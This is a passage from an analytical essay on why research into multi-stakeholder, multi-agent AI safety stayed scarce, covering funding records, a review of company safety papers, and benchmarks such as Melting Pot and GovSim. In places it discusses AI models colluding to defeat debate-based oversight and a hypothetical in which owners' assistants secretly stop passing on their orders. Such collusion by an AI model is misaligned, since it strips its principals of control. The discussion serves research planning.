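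Multi-agent research did receive funding. The Cooperative AI Foundation launched in May 2021, about five months after the paper *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, with a $15 million commitment from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit. Allan Dafoe, the paper's lead author, chaired the foundation's trustees until May 2025.

The $15 million was a pledge rather than an endowment the foundation could invest. The Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*, the official British record, lists no endowment income for 2022, 2023 or 2024. Nearly all the foundation's income in those years came from donations.

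| Year | Income | Total spending | Grants to institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | £2.42 million | £0.09 million | £0 |
| 2023 | £1.97 million | £2.35 million | £1.80 million |
| 2024 | £2.37 million | £1.73 million | £0.75 million |

Over the three years, the Cooperative AI Foundation took in £6.76 million and recorded £2.55 million in grants to institutions, or about 38% of its income. Its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024) shows that its 2024 income included $3 million from Macroscopic Ventures, part of a four-year commitment of $11.4 million. That commitment may overlap with the original $15 million, so adding the two could count the same money twice. The foundation ended 2024 with £2.72 million in reserve, and its policy required only about £150,000, so a lack of cash did not limit its grants that year.

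The official record also omits the largest sum. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements* lists a first major grant of $500,000 to Vincent Conitzer's Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University. The Center on Emerging Risk Research promised the lab another $3 million directly. The lab works on game theory for autonomous AI agents. Game theory is the branch of mathematics behind direction 29 in ARCHES. The foundation also paid for a researcher, Christian Schroeder de Witt, to join Jakob Foerster's new group at the University of Oxford. The group studies agents that take account of how other agents learn.

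By December 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation had listed twelve grants. A later list from the Cooperative AI Foundation adds two more that began in 2024. Eleven of the fourteen are in dollars and come to $3,086,800. They can be compared with Open Philanthropy's round of April 2022:

- the foundation's dollar grants: $3,086,800 ÷ $14,459,002 ≈ 21%
- the same grants plus the $3 million for Carnegie Mellon: $6,086,800 ÷ $14,459,002 ≈ 42%

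Using the highest published total for Open Philanthropy's round lowers the figures to 19% and 37%. Including the three grants in pounds and euros would raise them slightly. Neither figure is cooperative AI's share of all safety funding, because Open Philanthropy made many other grants, such as a further $562,128 it later gave Northeastern University for David Bau's research on interpreting large language models. But a single round of alignment grants was more than twice as large as four years of these dollar grants for cooperation, even counting the Carnegie Mellon money.

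Research on cooperation between artificial agents also covers more than many people delegating to many AI systems. Wolfram Barfuss, then at the University of Bonn, received €172,000 to study when agents learn to cooperate without their designer intending it. Matthias Gerstgrasser and David Parkes at Harvard University received $140,000 to study games in which one agent commits to a strategy before the others choose. These projects could inform multi/multi delegation, but they do not need a human stakeholder, so most of them would count as zero/multi in Critch's classification. A Stanford University project has people judge whether agents are helping or hindering each other, but these people are participants in an experiment, and the agents do not act for them.

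Ariel Procaccia's project at Harvard, with a grant of $233,264, is more clearly about several stakeholders. It uses each person's behaviour to infer what they want, then combines the results into one policy for an AI system. Its two methods are voting and Nash welfare, which multiplies together each stakeholder's benefit.

Suppose Ana and her two partners must choose how their shared assistant buys timber. Ana and one partner give a bold policy 9 points each, and the other partner gives it 1. All three give a cautious policy 5. Adding the scores favours the bold policy by 19 to 15, but multiplying them favours the cautious one by 125 to 81. If the partner who gave the 1 multiplies both her scores by ten, the sums become 28 for the bold policy and 60 for the cautious one, so her choice of scale reverses the result. Both products grow tenfold, so the cautious policy still wins by the same ratio.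 Multiplying therefore avoids having to decide whether one partner's point is worth as much as another's.

Procaccia's project is multi/single because the partners share one assistant. A funded project at Harvard on AI-assisted negotiation in humanitarian crises involves several human parties and includes tests with real negotiators. Wellman's project, with Mithun Chakraborty, covers settings that may contain both people and AI agents. Still, only a few of the fourteen grants funded work close to a study of rival owners and their rival assistants.

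### Whether good proposals were scarce

The foundation's 2024 accounts are the closest thing to a direct test of the funding explanation. The foundation held four open application rounds that year and received just over 350 applications. It funded three, worth £657,000 in total, and asked for revisions to two more worth about £170,000.

Cecilia Elena Tilli, who ran the grants, explained the result in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025* (December 2024). The awards used less than half of the year's grant budget, which must therefore have been more than £1.3 million. A large majority of proposals were out of scope, even though the foundation had deliberately defined cooperative AI as broadly as it could, and many of the others did not match its priorities. Tilli described this as a failure to communicate and to attract as many good proposals as the foundation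 could afford.

So the foundation turned down nearly everyone who applied, but it also received too few proposals it wanted to fund. That counts against the simplest funding explanation, that capable researchers had good projects ready and nobody would pay for them.

But the foundation's standards and staffing contributed to the shortage. It had too few people to handle the applications, so it hired extra reviewers and depended on senior researchers who mostly volunteered their time. It accepted no proposal without conditions or revisions. It encouraged several applicants with promising ideas when it rejected them, but they never applied again. Others resubmitted proposals that had little chance, so the 350 applications may represent considerably fewer projects. A funder with more staff to help people improve their ideas might have spent the whole budget.

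For 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation named research areas, asked for short outlines before full proposals, and gave the best applicants feedback in time for them to use it. It also opened a track for early-career researchers. By late July, it had listed three grants beginning in 2025 and mentioned four more still to be published, compared with three from all the 2024 rounds. This suggests the old process had been part of the problem. The comparison is rough, since the listed grants were small and one paid for a scoping study on international security, which is policy research. Interest in AI agents was also rising at the time.

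Students were easier to find. The foundation's first PhD fellowship, launched in autumn 2024, drew 150 applications, and reviewers judged 30% of them, about 45, relevant and of high quality. The fellowship was limited by its number of places, since it had only 16, eight of them fully funded. The field seems to have had many interested students but few experienced researchers with finished plans, which is normal when a subject is new and a doctorate takes years. A student who started in late 2024 could not have published much by December.

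The date of the $15 million commitment can also mislead, because for a while after May 2021 most researchers had no way to apply for the money. In its early announcements, the Cooperative AI Foundation said it could not yet accept grant applications, except perhaps for small and urgent requests. The evidence that money went unclaimed comes from 2024, and a project funded that year would normally publish its results later. Barfuss's 2023 grant had produced a paper on collective cooperation by the end of 2024, but the paper was still awaiting publication.

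The evidence from the two funders suggests different causes for the shortage of multi/multi work. Open Philanthropy chose the topics for its 2021 call before researchers applied, and those topics left little room for such work. In 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation had money but lacked suitable proposals. These explanations could both be true, because the larger funder's earlier choices may have influenced which skills researchers had by the time the smaller one opened applications. The grant records do not prove this, but it would explain why a year of open applications did not fill the gap.

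### Eighty papers from three companies

AI companies also pay for safety research directly. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) reviewed papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included papers that could help developers build systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, provided the paper was on a company's website or its first author listed the company as an affiliation. They searched the websites by hand and a large collection of preprints by title keywords.

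Delaney and colleagues drew up eleven categories from existing research agendas, including ARCHES, and from conversations with experts. They put each of the 80 papers into the category that fitted best.

| Category | Aim of the research | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Use human judgements in training, even where people struggle to judge | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's internal workings into concepts people understand | 19 |
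| Robustness | Improve a system's worst behaviour on unusual inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Find out whether a model has dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Detect and reduce attempts to gain power | 3 |
| Honest AI | Get models to report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build systems that are safe for stronger theoretical reasons | 2 |
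| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Build simple models that misbehave, in order to study them | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Prevent harm from a model even if it is misaligned | 0 |

Human feedback and interpretability make up 50 of the 80 papers, as we would expect if funders and companies shaped which research was done. The reviewers did look for multi-agent work, since their categories came partly from ARCHES.

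The count of zero multi-agent papers is too low, as Delaney and colleagues point out. DeepMind researchers had published on cooperation and social norms among AI agents, and had built test environments for them. The review missed some of these papers because the first author worked elsewhere, DeepMind's website did not link to them, or the title lacked the right keywords. Delaney and colleagues name four such works from 2022 and 2023. If all four were added to the multi-agent category, it would hold 4 of 84 papers, just under 5%, and rank fifth. A broader search would probably find more papers in the other categories too.

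The review's definition of safety also affects the count. Delaney and colleagues studied how companies develop safe systems. They excluded technical tools for AI governance and "systemic" safety, which changes the conditions in which AI systems operate. Some research on capacity oversight (direction 26) would fall into those excluded areas, so the 80 papers could not have included it, regardless of how much the companies had published.

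Their multi-agent category covers work on several AI systems, however many people are involved. A paper on combining several people's preferences would probably have gone under human feedback. So would research on debate, in which two copies of an AI system argue and a human judge decides who is right. Debate involves several systems, but its purpose is to help one person supervise AI. Delaney and colleagues note that collusion would ruin such schemes, because a model meant to expose another model's mistakes might help hide them. A company therefore has a reason to study collusion even if it cares only about aligning its own product.

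DeepMind had multi-agent researchers both before and after ARCHES. Its researchers began drafting *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* in 2019, and by 2022 a Game Theory and Multi-Agent team was publishing on how to develop and evaluate agents that interact. The team did not describe its work in terms of safety or large-scale risk. OpenAI's Superalignment team did more familiar safety research, such as using GPT-4 to write explanations of individual neurons in the older model GPT-2. OpenAI had disbanded that team by September 2024, so safety research on single models was not guaranteed lasting support either.

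The companies' leaders knew about multi-agent risks, so ignorance is a poor explanation for how little the companies published. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was a trustee of the Cooperative AI Foundation until March 2025, and Dafoe, its chair, worked at Google DeepMind. As Delaney and colleagues remark, this suggests more interest among leaders than the companies' publications show.

### Commercial incentives and harm to third parties

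Critch expected companies to pay for robustness and preference learning, which their products need, and to neglect harm to everyone else. He made this argument in most detail about research on side effects, where he distinguished accidents from externalities, which are harms to people outside a transaction. He then divided externalities into those with one source and those with several.

If Ana's assistant orders a hundred planks too many, that is an accident, and she will complain to the company that sold her the assistant. If the assistant's lorries block her neighbour's drive every morning, the neighbour can complain to Ana. But if twenty workshops' assistants buy so much timber that the forest disappears, no single company or owner has caused the loss. Critch expected researchers to deal with these problems in roughly that order. Legal systems are better at punishing harm when they can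 identify someone responsible, so a company can meet its legal duties and start selling while the forest is still unprotected.

Delaney and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering three incentives for companies to do safety research: a better reputation, compliance with regulation, and more useful products. People can trace a single model's failure to its developer, but it is harder to know whom to blame when several companies' systems interact badly. Governments will also find it harder to write rules for these interactions. Testing the systems together would require competitors to cooperate, which can raise antitrust concerns and put trade secrets at risk.

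Human feedback and robustness account for 41 of the 80 papers, which fits part of Critch's argument. Feedback from human raters began as a safety technique but also made chatbots more helpful, so companies had two reasons to work on it.

Companies also studied subjects with little obvious use in a product. Delaney and colleagues expected limits on power-seeking to make some AI systems less valuable, because a system that manages a supply chain, for example, has to plan and pursue goals persistently. They saw little commercial appeal in safety by design, and thought that research on model organisms might hurt a company by alarming the public or creating evidence for a lawsuit. Anthropic pioneered research on model organisms anyway. These three categories account for six papers, or 7.5% of the total.

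A company that publishes evidence of its own models' potential for deception has motives other than sales. All three companies began partly out of concern about large-scale AI risks, so their leaders' views about which risks were most serious probably mattered. Commercial incentives alone cannot explain why the companies studied some unprofitable subjects but apparently not multi-agent safety. The difference is small, though, since six papers over three categories is an average of two, and the DeepMind papers that the review missed would close the gap.

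Multi-agent research also has commercial uses. Delaney and colleagues expected it to become more valuable as companies released AI agents, which have to deal with other agents to do their jobs. Critch's argument still holds if one considers who benefits. A company that sells Ana assistants for buying, deliveries and cash will want them to work together, since she may cancel all three if they do not. It has much less to gain from protecting a forest that her competitors also use. One would therefore expect companies to make progress on single/multi problems before multi/multi problems.

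A less cynical explanation is that companies may have ignored the problem because it had not yet arisen. Before 2025, few people had AI agents that dealt with other people's agents. Either explanation fits the small number of papers up to 2024, but they lead to different predictions for when such agents are common. If companies then study the harm their agents jointly do to outsiders, without a law that requires it, Critch was too pessimistic.

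Critch thought that early technical research could change the incentives, because governments rarely demand something that looks impossible. A company can easily argue that nobody could meet a demand when the necessary methods are ten years away, but that is harder to argue when they are one year away or already exist. He therefore wanted computer scientists to prepare solutions before the political pressure came. By the same reasoning, neglect could sustain itself, because without research no rule is realistic, and companies then have little reason to pay for the research.

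### The calls of 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation and researchers from universities and companies published a long report on multi-agent risks. The foundation's *New Report* summarises three kinds of failure. AI agents may fail to coordinate despite sharing a goal, come into conflict because their goals differ, or collude when people would prefer them to compete. The foundation complained that developers built and tested AI systems in isolation even though the systems would soon interact.

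A much larger offer of money followed sixteen months later. On 11 June 2026, Google DeepMind, the charity Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced a joint call worth up to $10 million, with support from Google's charitable arm. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) opens with the admission that the past decade's work had been about individual models. The call has four priority areas:

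- realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces
- the behaviour of networks of agents, including how they fail and how new abilities emerge in a group
- systems for identity, reputation and commitment that let agents deal with each other securely
- ways to monitor large populations of agents and limit the harm they do together

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* makes nearly the same argument as Critch. The funders expect market forces to solve some multi-agent problems and others to "fall through the gaps", and they are funding work on the second group. They are particularly interested in agents that different people or organisations deploy on shared infrastructure. They note that most existing groups of agents still work for one owner, as Ana's three assistants do. Their list of earlier work includes ARCHES, published six years before.

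Google DeepMind's part in the call is some evidence against a strict reading of Critch's argument, since a company is helping to pay for research on harm that no single developer causes. However, its own products may benefit, and the call is for outside researchers. The $10 million is also a fairly small sum, a quarter of what Open Philanthropy planned to spend in its 2025 round. It would pay for ten projects at the upper limit of $1 million, or 33 at the lower tier's limit of $300,000. Schmidt Sciences also has a broader programme on trustworthy AI, but its first aim is to explain why a single model can come out of safety training with goals that fail in new conditions.

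The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* has a narrower subject that fits the multi/multi case well. The institute, a nonprofit, wants AI tools that prevent collusion and help groups of people coordinate, and agents that look for "Pareto-preferred" agreements, which leave at least one party better off and nobody worse off. For example, rival workshops might agree to buy timber in turn so that prices stay down and the forest can regrow.

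Research came before the funding in 2026, as it had in 2021. The funders say three recent papers inspired the joint call, including the foundation's risk report and a Google DeepMind paper on the safety of networks of AI agents. But by the end of 2024, the foundation had given grants to at least seven of the risk report's authors, including Conitzer, Foerster, Schroeder de Witt, Barfuss and Wellman. Most were established in multi-agent research before they applied, so the grants did not create their interest in the field, but they did pay for some of the time and staff their research required.

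The deadline for the joint call was 8 August 2026, and the funders expected to choose the winners that autumn. Papers from those projects will therefore come too late to explain any growth in multi-agent safety research in 2025 or the first half of 2026.

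## Whether researchers lacked benchmarks and model systems

The funders of the 2026 joint call put realistic test environments first among its priorities, so they evidently thought researchers still lacked them. According to the measurement explanation, researchers also lacked them from 2020 to 2024. Whether that is right depends on what existed then and whether safety researchers used it.

Some researchers did complain of a shortage at the time. A year after ARCHES, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* that multi-agent reinforcement learning had no broadly accepted benchmark. They thought this had slowed the field because nobody could compare algorithms like for like. Image recognition, by contrast, had ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures on which research groups competed. Leibo and colleagues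 had a reason to stress the gap, since they were introducing their own benchmark, but they made the complaint in 2021, so it was not an excuse invented later.

Experiments, like benchmarks, were rare. When Critch published his list of research areas in November 2020, one reader commented on social dilemmas, in which each party gains by acting selfishly but everyone loses if all of them do. The reader called work that used voting rules and similar mechanisms to make learning agents cooperate "sparse and very exploratory", and suspected there were many easy discoveries to make. The reader had not waited for a benchmark and was already trying to build on a paper about learning algorithms that vote repeatedly.

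### Test environments from 2019 to 2024

Overcooked-AI and Hanabi, two of the best-known environments, are older than ARCHES. In Overcooked-AI, two cooks, one of whom can be a person, make soup together in a cramped kitchen. Hanabi is a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and win or lose as a team. The AI Economist, from 2020, is a simulated economy where AI workers gather materials, build and trade while an AI planner sets their taxes. Cicero is an AI that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and often break their promises. Melting Pot is a large collection of games for learning agents, and GovSim and the Concordia Contest use agents built on language models.

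| Environment | Year | Builder | Players | Do humans take part? | Do those humans have differing interests? | What counts towards the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked-AI | 2019 | UC Berkeley | 2 | Yes, as the AI's partner | No | Soups the pair delivers |
| Hanabi | 2020 | Google, DeepMind and universities | 2 to 5 | Not in the standard test | – | The team's cards |
| AI Economist | 2020 | Salesforce | Several workers and a planner | In one follow-up experiment | Yes, each earns for themselves | Equality and productivity |
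| Melting Pot | 2021, enlarged 2022 | DeepMind | 2 to 16 in the first version | No | – | Average reward of the agents under test |
| Cicero | 2022 | Meta | 7 | Yes, as other players | Yes, within the game | Cicero's own results |
| Melting Pot contest | 2023 | Cooperative AI Foundation and partners | As in Melting Pot | No | – | As in Melting Pot |
| GovSim | 2024 | ETH Zürich and other universities | 5 | No | – | Survival of a shared resource, gains, equality |
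| Concordia Contest | 2024 | Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind and universities | Varies | No | – | The agent's results where cooperation pays |

The people in Overcooked-AI want the same thing as their AI partner. Cicero dealt with people whose aims conflicted, but they were the other players in its games, and it didn't act on anyone's behalf. The AI Economist comes closest to measuring human welfare, because its builders also tested its tax policies on paid participants. But it has one planner governing many people, which is multi/single delegation, as when Ana and her two partners share an assistant. None of the eight has several people who each delegate a task to their own AI system.

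### How Melting Pot tests and scores agents

Leibo and colleagues explain the purpose of Melting Pot with a company that makes self-driving cars. The company does not know whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and competitors' cars or the majority on the road. It needs cars that can manage in both cases, and that would not cause chaos if every car behaved as they do. A test runs as follows:

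1. Researchers train a group of agents in one of the games for as long as they like. In the original experiments, each agent trained for a billion steps.
2. The testers put these agents into a game with other agents that they have never met. DeepMind trained the strangers to behave in particular ways. In a game about keeping a river clean, for example, one stranger cleans only if others are cleaning.
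3. Everyone plays without further training. The agents under test are sometimes the majority and sometimes the minority. In another version of the test, copies of a single agent fill every place.
4. The testers average the rewards of the agents under test and compare the result with those of the best and worst agents they have tried.

A game called Commons Harvest contains a typical dilemma. Agents earn a point for every apple they eat. At each step, an empty spot may grow a new apple, with a probability that depends on how many apples are left close by:

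- three or more apples: 0.025
- two apples: 0.005
- one apple: 0.001
- no apples: 0

If agents always leave three apples in a patch of four neighbouring spots, the missing one grows back after 40 steps on average (1 ÷ 0.025), so the patch yields about 25 apples over a game of 1,000 steps. If they eat all four at the start, the patch yields only those four because nothing grows back. An agent on its own therefore has good reason to wait, but in a group, another agent may eat the last apple if it is spared.

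Now suppose that four trained agents share an orchard with one stranger. The four eat 30, 26, 24 and 20 apples, an average of 25. If the worst agents ever tested in this scenario averaged 5 and the best averaged 45, the score is:

(25 − 5) ÷ (45 − 5) = 0.5

The stranger's apples do not enter the calculation. It could have eaten 60 or gone hungry, and the score would still be 0.5.

This omission matters for safety because someone who chose agents by their main score would often choose the ones that left others worse off. Leibo and colleagues trained some agents to maximise their group's average reward and others to maximise their own. The agents trained for group reward generally scored lower, partly because they had met only cooperative partners in training and unfamiliar agents could exploit them. But those unfamiliar agents received more reward on average when playing with them than with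 the agents trained for their own reward.

Leibo and colleagues had anticipated this and proposed measuring the strangers' average reward, and how equally the strangers shared it, as an indication of how the agents might affect people. Researchers could therefore have used Melting Pot from 2021 to study harm to outsiders, which is close to what Critch thought companies would neglect. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) repeated the proposal and enlarged the collection from about 85 test scenarios to more than 250. It also allowed players in the same game to have different roles, which a simulation of owners, workers and customers would need.

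Few of these possibilities appear in the best-documented later uses of Melting Pot. *CoDreamer* (2024), a study of agents that learn to communicate, used four of the games but left out the tests with unfamiliar players. It also replaced the agents' separate rewards with their sum. Summing the rewards is a sensible way to study communication, but it gives all the players in every game the same goal.

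The 2023 Melting Pot contest drew more than 600 people. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* lists building agreement on how to measure cooperation as one of its aims. The organisers still ranked entries by the average reward of the agents under test. Their *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* compares that average with what the unfamiliar agents in the same games earned, and argues that cooperative intelligence needs other measures as well.

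The contest's ranking may not have rewarded cooperation. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond the high score* that the winning team wrote fixed rules for particular games. They also analysed the results on 51 scenarios that contestants had not seen, and found that the top entries tended to do well where a scenario required no cooperative ability. Some lower-ranked entries seemed to be better at cooperating.

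### Five language-model agents and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents built on the same language model share a resource for up to twelve simulated months. In the fishing version, the resource is a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The agents then learn what the others caught and discuss it in ordinary language. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than five tons remain, the stock collapses for good.

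Five agents can catch 10 tons of fish each from the lake every month indefinitely, because the 50 tons left double to 100. If each agent catches 12 tons instead, the fish run out in the third month. The first month's catch leaves 40 tons, which grow to 80, and the second month's leaves 20, which grow to 40. A third catch of the same size would take 60 tons, more than the lake holds.

Piatti and colleagues also wrote versions about sheep on a shared pasture and factories on a shared river, with the same arithmetic. They ran each version five times with every model, which makes 15 runs per model. Their main results cover 13 models, and the resource lasted all twelve months in this many runs:

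| Model | Runs in which the resource survived | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 53.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 46.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 of 15 | 40.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 3 of 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 6.7% |
| Eight other models | 0 of 120 | 0% |

The resource survived in 25 of 195 runs, or about 13%. Most of the models that failed in every run lost it in the first month or soon after. Piatti and colleagues also gave each model separate problems in which it had to work out a sustainable catch by guessing what the others would do. A model's accuracy on those problems accounted for 82% of the variation in how long its resource lasted. Because survival depended heavily on reasoning ability and these models are now old, current models may do much better.

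When the researchers removed the monthly discussion for the four best models, overuse of the resource rose by 22%. Survival increased by four months on average when they added a sentence to each agent's memory with the amount everyone could take before the stock began to shrink. Piatti and colleagues present this as a form of moral reasoning, in which one asks what would happen if everybody did the same. But the sentence also contained the correct number, so some of the improvement may have come from the agents not having to calculate it.

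In the experiment nearest to a multi/multi problem, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a fifth joined, instructed to maximise its own profit and disregard the others' welfare. The shared resource survived in 5 of 15 runs, compared with 8 without the newcomer, and a measure of equality among the agents fell from 94.4 to 71.7 out of 100. In one run that ended well, the newcomer first took a large catch, then reduced it after the others objected.

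GovSim arguably belongs in the narrow count of work that follows ARCHES. Piatti and colleagues cite ARCHES, together with two papers on cooperative AI, where they call for more effort on the safety of multi-agent systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation was among their funders. But the five agents in GovSim catch fish for themselves, and no person gains or loses by the result. Piatti and colleagues designed the platform so that people could take part, but they leave human participants and stakeholders with different interests to future work.

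The Concordia Contest of 2024 came a little closer. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. All teams used the same small language model and wrote programs that gave it a memory, a strategy and other aids. The organisers then placed the resulting agents in unfamiliar social situations. In one, the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, and each has to keep promises while satisfying influential people at home. In another, workers decide whether to strike for higher wages or keep earning while others strike.

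An elder who answers to villagers resembles an AI agent that answers to people, but the villagers are also simulated, so the contest measured how well agents handle characters in a story. The average score was 0.426 out of a theoretical maximum of 1, and only five agents clearly outperformed a simple agent the organisers used for comparison. Several contestants said their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios, so the low average may reflect agents fitted too closely to those scenarios rather than a limit on what language models could do.

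### AI agents without owners

From 2020 to 2024, researchers had many environments with several AI agents, but hardly any in which several people depended on those agents and the experimenter measured what the people got or could still control. A lack of benchmarks and model systems is a weak explanation for the scarcity of multi-agent safety work in general, because Melting Pot was available for more than half the period. It is a much stronger explanation for the scarcity of multi/multi work in the strict sense, which involves several people as well as several AI systems.

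Adding people would make the experiments more realistic and could also reveal when machines cooperate at humans' expense. Critch warned in 2020 that research on cooperation between machines could make it easier for them to cooperate or collude in ways that exclude humans, who are slower and worse at cooperating. Suppose the assistants of Ana and her rivals agree to share the forest and, to keep the agreement stable, stop passing on their owners' last-minute orders. GovSim would record twelve months of survival and nearly perfect equality, but its metrics would not capture the owners' loss of control over their businesses.

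According to Critch and Krueger, a multi/multi experiment could measure how well an outsider can understand someone else's AI system when she may examine it only a few times and must respect its owner's privacy. It could also measure whether one group's technology lets it dominate another, which they suggest studying long before any system could dominate humanity. For human-compatible equilibria, a researcher could test how well a program that models a person predicts that person's play.

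### What a multi/multi benchmark would need

A benchmark for Ana's timber market would start with people who each run a workshop and have real money at stake. Each would have an AI assistant from a different developer, because five copies of one model may cooperate for reasons that would not apply to competitors' products. The *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes GovSim's agents as five instances of the same model, so the original design did not test a mix of models.

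The researchers would then record what each owner earned, what happened to the forest and to people outside the market, and whether the owners could explain, correct and stop what their assistants were doing. They would also have to test each assistant alone, because otherwise they could not tell a failure of the group from the failure of a single bad assistant.

These outcomes are hard to combine into a score because people disagree about what a good result is. Smith and colleagues decided beforehand which actions in each scenario were cooperative. They acknowledge that this let them avoid comparing one person's welfare with another's. A designer can do this in a story about two villages, but it would not settle whether a market that makes Ana rich and ruins one competitor is better than one in which both get by. Piatti and colleagues reported several measures because they thought no single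 number could describe what had happened to the group.

Another difficulty is that the worst outcomes in ARCHES arrive gradually. In one example, a business owner outsources her blog step by step, and each step is reasonable when she takes it. An hour-long experiment would probably end during an early step, such as choosing the layout. Researchers can speed up a simulated lake by declaring that a month has passed, but participants do not get used to relying on a machine any faster.

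Human participants would cost less than one might expect, and most of the expense would come from keeping a benchmark that includes them up to date. GovSim's main results required 195 runs with five agents each, or 975 places. Putting a person behind each agent for an hour at $15 would cost $14,625, well within an ordinary research grant. Holding twelve weekly sessions to let habits form would raise that to $175,500. Each further model would add 75 places, and each variation, such as a greedy newcomer, would need its own runs. Researchers can rerun software cheaply whenever a new model comes out, but people who have played once already know the game.

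Simulating the owners with cognitive models or language models would be cheaper than using real people and could reveal crude failures. But a simulated owner will give up control only in the ways its designer or training data allows, and one of the experiment's main purposes is to find out how real people give it up.

### Whether anyone wanted such a benchmark

These difficulties might explain the lack of technical work even if researchers were interested in multi/multi problems. Alternatively, few researchers may have built ways to study these problems because few cared about them.

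The unused options favour this second reading. Melting Pot offered measures of the strangers' welfare from 2021, GovSim was open to human players from 2024, and Overcooked-AI had put people and AI systems in one kitchen before ARCHES appeared. None of these was a multi/multi benchmark, but each could have been adapted into one. A safety researcher who urgently wanted to study two owners with two AI cooks could have run a crude first experiment by giving the cooks different recipes and paying each owner when their own cook's recipe was finished.

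The author lists also suggest a small community. Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind co-wrote both Melting Pot papers, the report on the Concordia Contest, the analysis by Tešić and colleagues, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report on multi-agent risks. Max Kleiman-Weiner and Zhijing Jin, who share first authorship of the GovSim paper with Giorgio Piatti, came to the subject from moral psychology and language processing. If many safety researchers had wanted these environments, more of them would probably have built one.

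Building a test environment took a lot of work, at least before language models. Leibo and colleagues compared creating a single one to designing a new computer game. They used trained agents to supply the variety, which saved labour but required a great deal of computing. They trained a full set of agents separately for each of 21 games and several learning methods. A doctoral student interested in ARCHES could not have done this in 2020. Language models made building environments much easier, because a designer can describe a scenario such as a lake in a few paragraphs, and GovSim followed within about a year of GPT-4. This timing fits the view that some researchers already wanted to run such experiments but needed an easier way to do it.

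Contest turnout also shows that people will work on a multi-agent problem when somebody else has built the environment and defined the score. Hundreds of people joined the Melting Pot contest, and 197 took part in the Concordia Contest, where 25 teams submitted agents. They may have come for the prizes or the experience, and entering a contest takes less commitment than founding a research programme.

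Both readings are probably true, but of different people. The researchers best able to build environments wanted to study cooperation between agents, and they built good environments for that. Those most worried about many people delegating to many AI systems mostly wrote research agendas. There is little evidence that they asked the environment builders for one with human stakeholders and could not get it.

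### Interpretability without a standard benchmark

A missing benchmark is not enough to keep a safety topic small, since interpretability grew without an agreed way to measure success. It was the second-largest category in Delaney and colleagues' review of company papers, even though researchers at the time had no generally accepted test of whether an explanation of a network's inner workings was correct. They argued about how to judge explanations, used several partial checks and published anyway.

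Interpretability researchers did have a model system. Anyone could download a trained network and look inside it. Researchers could all study the same network, it didn't change from day to day, and it was a small version of the systems people were worried about. Biologists use fruit flies in much the same way, and they don't need a benchmark to start work.

Multi/multi research, which concerns many humans and many AI systems, had no ready-made system to study. To see how rival owners and their AI assistants behave together, researchers would have had to find a setting where they already interacted or build one. Financial markets came closest, since competing firms' algorithms had traded there for years, but firms keep those programs and their records private. In a February 2025 report, the Cooperative AI Foundation still described groups of AI agents as relatively rare and said that most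 of the dynamics it was warning about had not yet emerged. It called for new methods of detecting when they do.

The lack of model systems therefore explains the neglect more convincingly than the lack of benchmarks, but it fits the four multi/multi directions unevenly. Researchers interested in reimplementation security could download a model and try to remove its safeguards. Critch and Krueger noted that the game-playing experiments suggested for capacity oversight were already common, and work on human-compatible equilibria could begin with a proof. Social contract learning was affected most, because researchers need a society in which to study a social contract.

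### Experiments since GovSim

Other researchers took up GovSim quickly. The reproducibility study appeared about a year after the original. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses the same kind of shared resource in its experiments and cites several recent studies of cooperation between language-model agents. In those studies, Hugo Dante examined the effect of sanctions in July 2025, Siyue Ren and colleagues studied reputation in January 2026, and Ryan Faulkner and colleagues, including Leibo and Jin, let groups of agents elect leaders in April 2026. The paper also cites CoopEval, a benchmark that compares several mechanisms for sustaining cooperation.

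The measurement explanation predicts this pattern, although the rise of AI agents in 2025 would have produced some of these papers without GovSim. The newer papers also follow GovSim's choice of subject by studying sanctions, reputation and elections among AI agents. An environment with human owners would presumably have led researchers to ask what the owners could do.

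## Before and after the turn to language models

The language models used in GovSim may also have drawn safety researchers towards testing one model at a time. If that caused the scarcity of multi/multi work, such work should have been growing before the turn to language models.

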